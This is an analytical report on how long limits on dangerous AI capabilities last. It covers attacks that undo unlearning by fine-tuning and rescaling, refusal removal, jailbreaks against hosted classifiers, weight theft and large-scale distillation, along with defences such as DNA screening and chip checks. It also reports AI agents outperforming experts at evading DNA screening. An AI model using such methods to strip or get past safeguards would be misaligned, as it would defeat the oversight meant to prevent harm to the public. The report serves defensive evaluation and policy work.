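The paper refutes the idea that a large number of steps proves the knowledge is gone or will be slow to return. The number describes one attack on one version of the weights, and an attacker can choose another. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attacker down. Their experiment doesn't show how larger models would behave. It also gave the attacker a ready-made set of questions with correct answers, so it doesn't show what collecting data would cost or whether the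 people a developer worries about would have the expertise to use it.

They found a similar weakness in unlearning, using a very small language model. After unlearning, the model needed 280 steps to recover a skill, but only 25 once they had rescaled it. They made this comparison only once. Before any recovery steps, the model gave identical answers with and without rescaling, so no test of those answers could have predicted the difference.

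### What a convincing test would need

A developer who wants to show that a limit will last has to assume that the attacker will keep trying. Zloczower and colleagues recommend continuing an attack well beyond the length the defence was built for, and measuring both harmfulness and general ability throughout. Testers should also run the same attack on an undefended model, because a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without that comparison. They also borrow a check from older work on computer security, which is that doubling the length of an attack shouldn't make it more successful. If it does, the original attack was too short to prove anything, because almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

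Testers also need to search for the fastest attack by trying different training methods and settings and, given Rosati and colleagues' result, by rescaling the model before training it. They should report which weights they trained and how much tuning they did, so that others can compare defences. Other people found the problem with TAR by repeating the attack with the examples in a new order, so testers need to run each attack several times, and at least some of them should have had no part in building the defence.

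Most research on tamper resistance covers only fine-tuning, but a user can also interfere with the model while it runs, give it documents, combine it with another model or phrase a request cleverly. A defence that holds against one of these methods may fail against two together. Casper and colleagues know of no set of tests that covers them all. Testing every combination would be too expensive, and researchers don't yet know which combinations they could safely skip.

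The result would be more useful if it were reported in money, data and skill rather than in training steps. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer could judge much better who could restore an ability from a statement such as "two experts needed three months and $200,000 to restore this ability." The testers should also check the ability itself, with new questions and with tasks closer to real work than multiple choice.

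Few developers publish even a basic version of such a test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one for a leading open-weight model, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

The amount of dangerous material an attacker would need may be the most important thing to measure, and it is also the most awkward. Somebody has to collect the material and train a model on it, which creates what the safeguard is supposed to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues worked with stand-ins for this reason and did not release the documents they had filtered out. A government laboratory that already handles such material could run the experiment more safely, but it might not be able to publish enough detail for others to check the result.

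## How long does keeping the weights private hold a capability back?

Researchers don't yet know how to limit a model's abilities in a way that someone with its weights can't undo. A developer can instead keep the weights private and let people use the model only as a service. The limit then lasts until somebody steals the weights, copies the model's abilities from its answers, or trains an equally good model and publishes its weights.

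### What a developer can do with a model it hosts

A hosted model can have several safeguards. The developer first checks who holds the account. A classifier, a smaller program trained to recognise risky material, screens each request before the model answers, and another can screen the answer before the customer sees it. The developer also keeps a log, so its staff can look for misuse the classifiers missed and close the accounts involved. When someone finds a way around a classifier, the developer can retrain it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently.

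For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on choosing who could use the model. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it commercially (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model for defence. These included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro.

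On 9 June Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, they pass those requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

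Passing a request to a weaker model has an advantage over refusing it. A customer with a harmless question still gets an answer, along with a message that the weaker model wrote it, as the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* describes. Someone with a harmful question may talk the weaker model, Opus 4.8, out of refusing, but they still get only what it can do. To reach the stronger model, they have to disguise the request well enough that the classifiers don't recognise it.

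Anthropic says fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the switch, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Most of those sessions are probably harmless. Suppose that 3% of sessions trigger it and that one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious session, 299 of every 300 sessions they divert would be harmless. Anthropic also keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to help find misuse, which some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may not accept.

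### The shutdown in June

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had tested its classifiers extensively before the launch against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic said it had found no universal jailbreak. This did not reassure the US government, which ordered Anthropic three days after the launch to keep every foreign national from using the new models.

Schneier's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) and WIRED's *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* both report that Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were American. According to WIRED, the Trump administration acted because it believed people could disable Fable's guardrails and get the full abilities of Mythos 5, but neither account describes a test that confirmed this. Schneier writes that the government classified Fable as a dangerous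 munition, while WIRED mentions only an export-control directive.

The public had access to Fable again by 1 September at the latest, when Anthropic released version 5.1. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model in this way, even for a day. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find flaws, and a group of cybersecurity leaders wrote to the administration that weekend to call the order misguided. AISI considers it a benefit of open-weight models that their providers can't change or withdraw them.

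### Theft and leaks

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files publicly online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but hobbyists were soon running the model on their own computers. That July, Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to the public.

Meta chose who received LLaMA, but each recipient got a complete copy, so a single leak was enough to spread the model beyond them. Anthropic's partners send requests to Mythos and never receive its weights. A careless partner could leak a password, which Anthropic can cancel, but couldn't leak the model.

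A thief has to break into the developer's computers or recruit an employee to get a hosted model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
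| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND's researchers judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but explicitly excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that make a determined effort to get its weights.

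One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it in 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which would give the staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

Outsiders can't easily tell how good this security is, because developers publish their goals but rarely the detailed results of attempts to break in. No theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, which is mildly encouraging, but this is weaker evidence against theft by spies, who would try to hide it. A thief would immediately have the model's full abilities, without the classifiers, the account checks or the log.

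### Learning from a model's answers

A rival that can't get the weights can still try distillation, which means training a student model on the teacher's answers to a large number of prompts. Call a prompt x and the tokens of the teacher's answer y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where q is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing everything before it. The total is small when the student would probably have written the same answer itself.

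Training a model on a private model's outputs can be very cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers collected 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's models for less than $500, then used them to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model for less than $100. In a short comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's model, although Alpaca often got facts wrong.

The student doesn't acquire the teacher's server-side safeguards, and its makers can delete refusals from the training examples. The teacher's classifiers still limit what the student can learn directly, because the student's makers never receive the blocked answers. Distillation should therefore spread general skills such as programming and planning more easily than closely guarded facts about viruses. General skills may be enough for hacking, which is mostly reading and writing code.

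In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot makes the open-weight Kimi models. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result. But if the figures are even roughly right, Anthropic's account checks didn't prevent copying on a very large scale.

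Fable 5's classifiers now treat distillation as a separate risk category, and when they detect a rival doing it, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. But a rival can still collect training data with prompts that look ordinary, and weakening the answers to those prompts would also affect ordinary customers, who pay for good answers.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a developer distilled a model or trained it independently. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that researchers suspected Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Distillation would explain the model's rapid progress, but so would good engineering. Its weak safeguards don't settle the question, since Z.ai would have had to add its own in both cases. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it set, according to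 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found, however, that the model blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did.

### Rivals who catch up by themselves

Another closed developer, OpenAI, matched Mythos Preview almost at once. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that by late June OpenAI had made a more capable and more permissive specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on key tests. Both companies make organisations register before using their best models for hacking. The ability therefore stayed on the two companies' servers, but Anthropic no longer decided alone who could use it.

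Open-weight developers took longer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after releasing the weights of GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Axios adds that the company had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. A developer with a good base model can therefore add a dangerous ability without paying to train a whole new model.

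Z.ai also used staged access, but only for two weeks, while selected security partners tested the model. It then published the weights under a licence with almost no conditions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Some observers doubt that Chinese developers can keep up. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that they lack the most advanced chips and enough data. But the think-tank report *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable open-weight models. Any one of them can end a closed developer's advantage, so the lag depends on the fastest developer rather than the average.

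### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured the lag on an index that combines many tests. He counted the days from when the public could first use a closed model with at least the same score to when the open model's weights were published. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

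Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. The research group Epoch AI keeps a separate index for it, on which GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in October. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the closed leaders had been at that level six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They put Mythos Preview at 165 and say the best closed models had since reached 171.

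Other measurements range more widely.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
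| AISI | Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference between three months and six comes from when the counting stops. Barry's figure runs to the middle of October, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, when the model was only about five months behind. Raschka's figure for Kimi grew by a month in the same way. The lag at release better measures how long a closed developer had an ability to itself, while the later figure measures how outdated the best open-weight model has become. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that resets with every round of releases.

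The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only publicly available ones and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview 63 days before Fable 5 came out. If Mythos Preview already matched Fable 5 on his index, Amazon's Ergo was about eight months behind at release rather than six.

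The measured lag also depends on the type of test. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI then tested them on simulated company networks, including one where the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A long attack requires a model to keep to a plan and recover from mistakes, which short tasks barely test. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

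Open-weight models also look better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, on purpose or by accident. The private tests are probably a better guide to what an attacker could do with an open-weight model.

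These findings don't establish that hacking always spreads more slowly than other abilities. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some of Epoch's scores rest on only a few tests. It is also unclear whether lags are growing or shrinking. AISI's lag for hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the average lag for overall ability rose from about three months to four over a similar period.

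How long Mythos Preview's head start lasted depends on what counts as matching it. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", which would put the head start at just under five months. By Epoch's scores, no open-weight model had quite matched it after six months. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous abilities, told WIRED to prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", and the shortest of those figures was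 about right.

### What the fall in cost adds

An ability can be out of reach because it is expensive, even when anyone is allowed to use it. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, something that costs C today will cost

C / 13^(m/12)

after m months. Over six months the divisor is the square root of 13, or about 3.6.

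In October, researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 write working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If that price fell at the same rate, it would change as follows.

| Time from now | Cost divided by | Cost of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | about $530 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | about $280 |
| 1 year | 13 | about $77 |
| 2 years | 169 | about $6 |

AISI's measurements allow a rough check. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. This 2.5-fold fall is close to the 2.4-fold fall that Epoch's rate predicts. But Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall in five months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices typically fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would make the six-month divisor 2.2 to 3.2. The formula therefore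 estimates the average fall fairly well but is unreliable for any single task.

A closed developer's advantage can therefore end fairly suddenly. The first open-weight model to match an older closed one usually lacks enforceable safeguards and costs a fraction of the original price. Matching the older model soon takes less hardware, too. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

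### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

Schneier thinks restricting a single model achieves little. He expects other leading developers to be no more than a few months behind and open-weight developers less than a year behind, and the measurements broadly support this. He also argues that much of a model's power comes from its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools and breaks a job into steps. After Mythos showed what was possible, other people set out to build harnesses that would get similar results from existing models. By his account, a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few hacking results that Anthropic had made verifiable.

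This is good evidence that experts didn't need Mythos, but weaker evidence about everybody else. Schneier himself writes that Fable stood out for how little expertise it required from the user, and that it put abilities experienced developers already had "within easy reach of everyone". If so, keeping such a model behind safeguards does hold some capability back from people who couldn't build a harness, and they greatly outnumber those who could.

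Schneier concedes that a delay might be useful if the world used it to agree on what to do, but he sees no institution that could bring about such an agreement. Software companies can still use the time to repair their own products without one. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period in which people with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. A restriction on a hacking model could be worthwhile if it lasts until the most important repairs are done, just as Denuvo's game protection only had to last through the early weeks of sales.

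Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode, told WIRED that the question is whether a restriction reduces the risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". By that standard, Project Glasswing was well designed, since defenders had the model and the public did not. The June order did worse because it stopped Anthropic's defenders from using Mythos 5 while developers elsewhere kept working, which used up some of the head start that Anthropic's restrictions had created.

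The case for delay is harder to judge outside hacking. AISI warns that its results don't carry over to other abilities, and there is much less published evidence on the lag in dangerous biology. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biology tasks too. A few months gives a company plenty of time to fix a program, but developing a vaccine takes much longer.

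## What still works after the weights are public?

Someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals has a program that will try to answer anything. To do serious harm with the answers, they usually need something else. Making a virus takes DNA, breaking into a computer takes an unrepaired flaw, and running one of the largest models takes expensive hardware. Checks on these things don't depend on the model refusing, so they still work after someone has retrained it.

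### Screening DNA orders

Biologists usually order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Some instead make it in their own laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about DNA orders to 2002, when scientists in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. DNA then cost more than $10 per nucleotide, or letter of the sequence. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, by Baum and colleagues, the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

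A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Baum and colleagues treat the comparison as a question about sets. Their software looks at pieces of a fixed length. Call β the pieces found in controlled sequences, β′ the altered pieces that would probably still work, and α the pieces that also occur in harmless organisms and common laboratory tools. The software looks for pieces that belong to

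(β + β′) − α

Dangerous and harmless organisms share a lot of DNA, so without subtracting α the software would raise far too many false alarms.

DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter showed how patchy the screening was by ordering a short piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name, for delivery to a house in London. The US government published guidance in 2010 but did not make screening compulsory.

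Twenty years after the *Guardian* story, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) found that the voluntary system still had large gaps. With the knowledge of law enforcement, the researchers ordered pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus or the poison ricin from 38 suppliers. They used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of an office without a laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the DNA, and only one of them asked for evidence that anyone had authorised the work.

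Each piece was legal to sell and harmless by itself. Several companies in the industry's screening consortium said they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because the law allowed it and delaying legal orders would send customers to less careful competitors. They also couldn't see what the same customer had ordered elsewhere. The result is better evidence about the rules and the market than about the screening software. It also doesn't show that the buyer could have started an epidemic, because turning DNA into an infectious virus takes further skill.

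Warnings had little effect. Some weeks later, after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to the suppliers, the researchers ordered again from eight American companies outside the consortium. All eight shipped the orders without asking for authorisation. A legal duty seems to work better. After France publicised a rule in 2024 covering certain longer pieces of DNA, more of the suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including companies that had previously turned down free ones.

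### The new American rules

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The software's operators must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against their institution.

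NIST will also write a common list of dangerous sequences and test the screening tools by trying to get past them. A common list should help because the tools sometimes disagree over what counts as dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreements came mostly from a single tool differing from the rest, and traced these to different definitions of a dangerous sequence or different search methods.

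The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt, who helped run the test of 38 suppliers, also welcomed it but thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap. Other gaps are easier to close on paper than in practice:

- Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals don't have to follow the rules.
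- The rules apply only in the United States. Edison and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese suppliers, none of which they tested, have 40% of the world market.
- Benchtop machines already in use don't need the new safeguards. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them, but doesn't require it.
- NIST has to do a great deal of work quickly and may not get the money for it.

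Esvelt hopes suppliers will start screening every customer, since many serve both federally funded and private laboratories. NTI is less optimistic, because a supplier with only private customers saves money by not screening. Two bills in Congress would extend the screening requirement to all suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA.

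Other governments would have to act too. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) notes similar initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards so they can keep selling to the American market.

### How good would screening have to be?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, 72% of all suppliers would stop it. A buyer who picked one supplier at random would succeed 28% of the time, and a buyer who tried five would have an 81% chance of finding at least one that shipped.

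These odds look poor partly because they leave out reporting. The buyer's first order would raise an alarm in 72% of cases, and if suppliers reported these alarms to the police, the buyer might never get to place a fifth order. The calculation also assumes that buyers don't know which suppliers are lax, so Monrad and colleagues want to keep them uncertain. A published list of suppliers that failed a test would help regulators, but it would also help buyers looking for a lax supplier.

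Unlike refusal training, DNA screening can improve after a dangerous model is public. In 2025, researchers led by Wittmann showed that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software missed. *BioFirewall* (2026) recounts that they told the companies privately and worked with four of them on repairs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that detection then improved substantially. One repair at a supplier protects against everyone who orders there, whatever model they used. But attackers may find new gaps. *BioFirewall* also cites a test in which AI agents did better than the median expert on tasks that included evading DNA screening.

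Benchtop machines are a weaker point because their owners control them. The new policy requires these machines to refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This is a built-in lock, much like the one on a games console. It may hold fairly well, since few laboratories have a reason to break it and each machine is a physical object. But if somebody found a software workaround, other owners of the same model might be able to reuse it.

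Screening also covers only one route to a dangerous organism. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

An attacker with an unrestricted model can't use a flaw that the owner of the target computer has fixed. So software makers can reduce the harm a hacking model does by finding flaws before attackers have a similar model. Project Glasswing's partners, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws.

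That figure counts discoveries, and a discovery protects nobody until someone confirms the flaw, writes a repair that doesn't break anything else, and distributes it. The people who run the software then have to install the repair, and many take a long time. In March 2017, Microsoft repaired the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. The attack still infected more than 200,000 computers, including many in English hospitals. Many websites still supported the weak encryption behind the FREAK flaw fifteen years after anybody needed it.

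A simple model shows how much installation matters. If half of the remaining unrepaired computers get the repair in every period of length h, the share still vulnerable after time t is

2^(−t/h)

Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of open-weight models. If finding and repairing a flaw takes two of those months, three are left for installing the fix.

| Time for half the remaining computers to install the repair | Still vulnerable after three months |
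|---|---|
| 2 weeks | about 2% |
| 1 month | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 71% |

Web browsers, which mostly update themselves, belong near the top of the table. Hospital equipment and factory controllers belong near the bottom or below it, because their owners may have to stop work to install updates, and some devices never receive fixes. A hospital would benefit much more from a device that updated itself than from a head start twice as long.

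Publishing a repair also shows attackers where to look, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI has made this analysis much easier. Attacks on known flaws, like the ones GLM-5.3 wrote for the Chrome browser, mainly threaten people who haven't updated. An effort that finds thousands of flaws at once can therefore put people who are slow to update at more risk for a while, even though it makes everyone who updates safer. Leaving the flaws alone would probably be worse, because attackers with the next open-weight model could find them too, and nobody would have a repair.

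Open weights can help defenders because a hospital's suppliers can use an open-weight model to search for flaws without being Glasswing partners. The suppliers still need staff who can act on the results.

### Checks by cloud providers

The largest open-weight models run on hardware that few people own, so many users rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) considers what a provider could check.

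A company that rents out computers could verify its customers' identities, as banks do. Critics have argued that such proposals conflict with privacy rules. Knowing a customer's name also doesn't reveal what the customer will do with the computers.

A cloud provider could look for signs of misuse in the work its customers run. This is easiest when the provider runs the model and the customer only sends requests. An automatic program could scan the requests and keep records only when it finds strong signs of something specific, such as work on a pathogen. Monitoring is much harder when a customer rents bare machines and installs their own software, which is how somebody would probably use a large model with its refusals removed. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring in this case might require advances in confidential computing, which lets computers process data that the provider can't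 read. Even then, they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal and affordable.

A provider could also watch how much computing each customer uses. Searching a large body of code for flaws takes many model runs, which might stand out. This might not work for long, because ordinary customers use more computing every year.

Goemans and colleagues find these checks most promising in combination. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of them malicious, and two checks each wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. Either check alone would flag about 10,000 honest customers, too many to investigate. If their errors were unrelated, both would flag only about 100 of the same honest customers. In practice the errors would overlap, because a legitimate security company searching for flaws would trigger both checks. The provider would need to know who that customer was, so identity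 checks would help clear honest customers as well as catch malicious ones.

Cloud checks don't cover models that people run at home, and those models have trailed the leading ones by a year or less. Users can also get more out of a small model by letting it work for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite a method in which a model combines many attempts at an answer. Using this method, a model with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A cloud check on a given ability may therefore cover most users for about a year, then fewer and fewer. It would remain useful for longer against attacks that need many copies of a model running at once.

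A customer can also rent from a provider in a country without such checks. The evidence on all of this is thin, and Goemans and colleagues say nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

### Takedowns by hosting sites

People usually get open-weight models from a few large websites, which can refuse to host a file. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes these sites and the companies that deploy models as the main places where anyone can still check users or monitor use after a release.

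In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models without safeguards in November, one of them updated only days earlier. Another uploader described a GLM-5.3 version as built for attacks and claimed to have tested its ability to produce ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

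The site's rules concern what a model is designed for, and the clearest evidence of that is its maker's description, so an uploader can keep the same weights online by describing them more carefully. A rule based on testing would be harder to avoid. A site could send each new model a fixed set of harmful requests and restrict any model that refused almost none of them. These tests would cost little for small models and a lot for the largest. They would also catch models that never had refusal training or that researchers modified for good reasons, so the site would need a way to give their users access. One of the remaining models already requires users to accept conditions before downloading it, but that proves little about who they are.

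People who already have copies can still share them elsewhere, just as music sharing continued after Napster shut down. But a takedown makes a model harder to find for people who wouldn't search very hard, including some would-be criminals. Nobody has measured how many. A useful study would compare downloads of similar models before and after a large site removed one of them.

### Checks built into chips

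Governments could ask chipmakers to build checks into the hardware that runs AI models. The proposals mostly concern where a chip is or what it may run.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that no other computer can answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can't be farther away than

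c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or about 1,000 if the signal went through glass fibre, where light is slower. A late reply is harder to interpret, because a congested network would also cause one. The method can show that a chip is where its owner says, but it can't find a chip that has gone missing.

A more ambitious approach is to limit usage by encrypting a model's weights so that they work only on chips holding an authorised key. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes this as promising in concept, but nobody has demonstrated it on a leading model. It also shares a weakness with the encryption on high-definition discs, because the chip's owner would have both the encrypted weights and the hardware containing the key. Anyone who extracted the decrypted weights could then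 run them on any other chip.

A check in a chip is a capability cap, and some of the conditions that helped earlier caps last also apply to it. AI chips are scarce, few companies make the best ones, and an attacker who had to physically open a chip would have to repeat the work on every chip. A chip could also need regular renewal of its permission to run, which the maker could stop if someone broke the check.

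Other conditions are unfavourable. Smugglers would make a lot of money by defeating a location check, and a government whose companies depended on the chips could assign its best engineers to the task. Honest foreign customers may also object to hardware that another country can restrict. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none and should never have any. Huawei would gain customers if buyers believed that Nvidia's chips did have back doors.

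Nvidia accidentally removed its mining limiter with one of its own drivers, which shows the risk of relying on locks that depend on software. The Xbox One's lock is a more encouraging precedent, but its attackers were mostly hobbyists, and Microsoft needed it to last for only one generation of consoles.

Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip was, not which model it was running. It wouldn't stop someone in a permitted country from misusing a model. Millions of AI chips already in use have no such check and would keep working for years.

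### Watermarks and licence terms

A watermark is a hidden mark that shows where something came from. AI developers can put one in what a model writes. In one common method, the program running the model uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the words. If G of T words come from the favoured halves, a detector calculates

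z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

In ordinary text of 200 words, about 100 would come from the favoured halves. If 140 did, z would be about 5.7, and the odds of that happening by chance would be less than one in 10 million.

With an open-weight model, the user's own software chooses the words, so the user can leave out the step that marks the text. Researchers have tried training the model to produce marked text without that step, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that users can still strip such marks by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights. Developers can also mark the weights themselves to recognise altered copies later. Users can defeat this too, but doing so takes some effort, so the marks may help investigators trace careless users.

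A watermark can prevent harm only indirectly. It could help a newspaper identify a faked photograph if the person who made it used software that left the mark in. It is no use against someone who asks a model for help with a virus and never publishes the answer.

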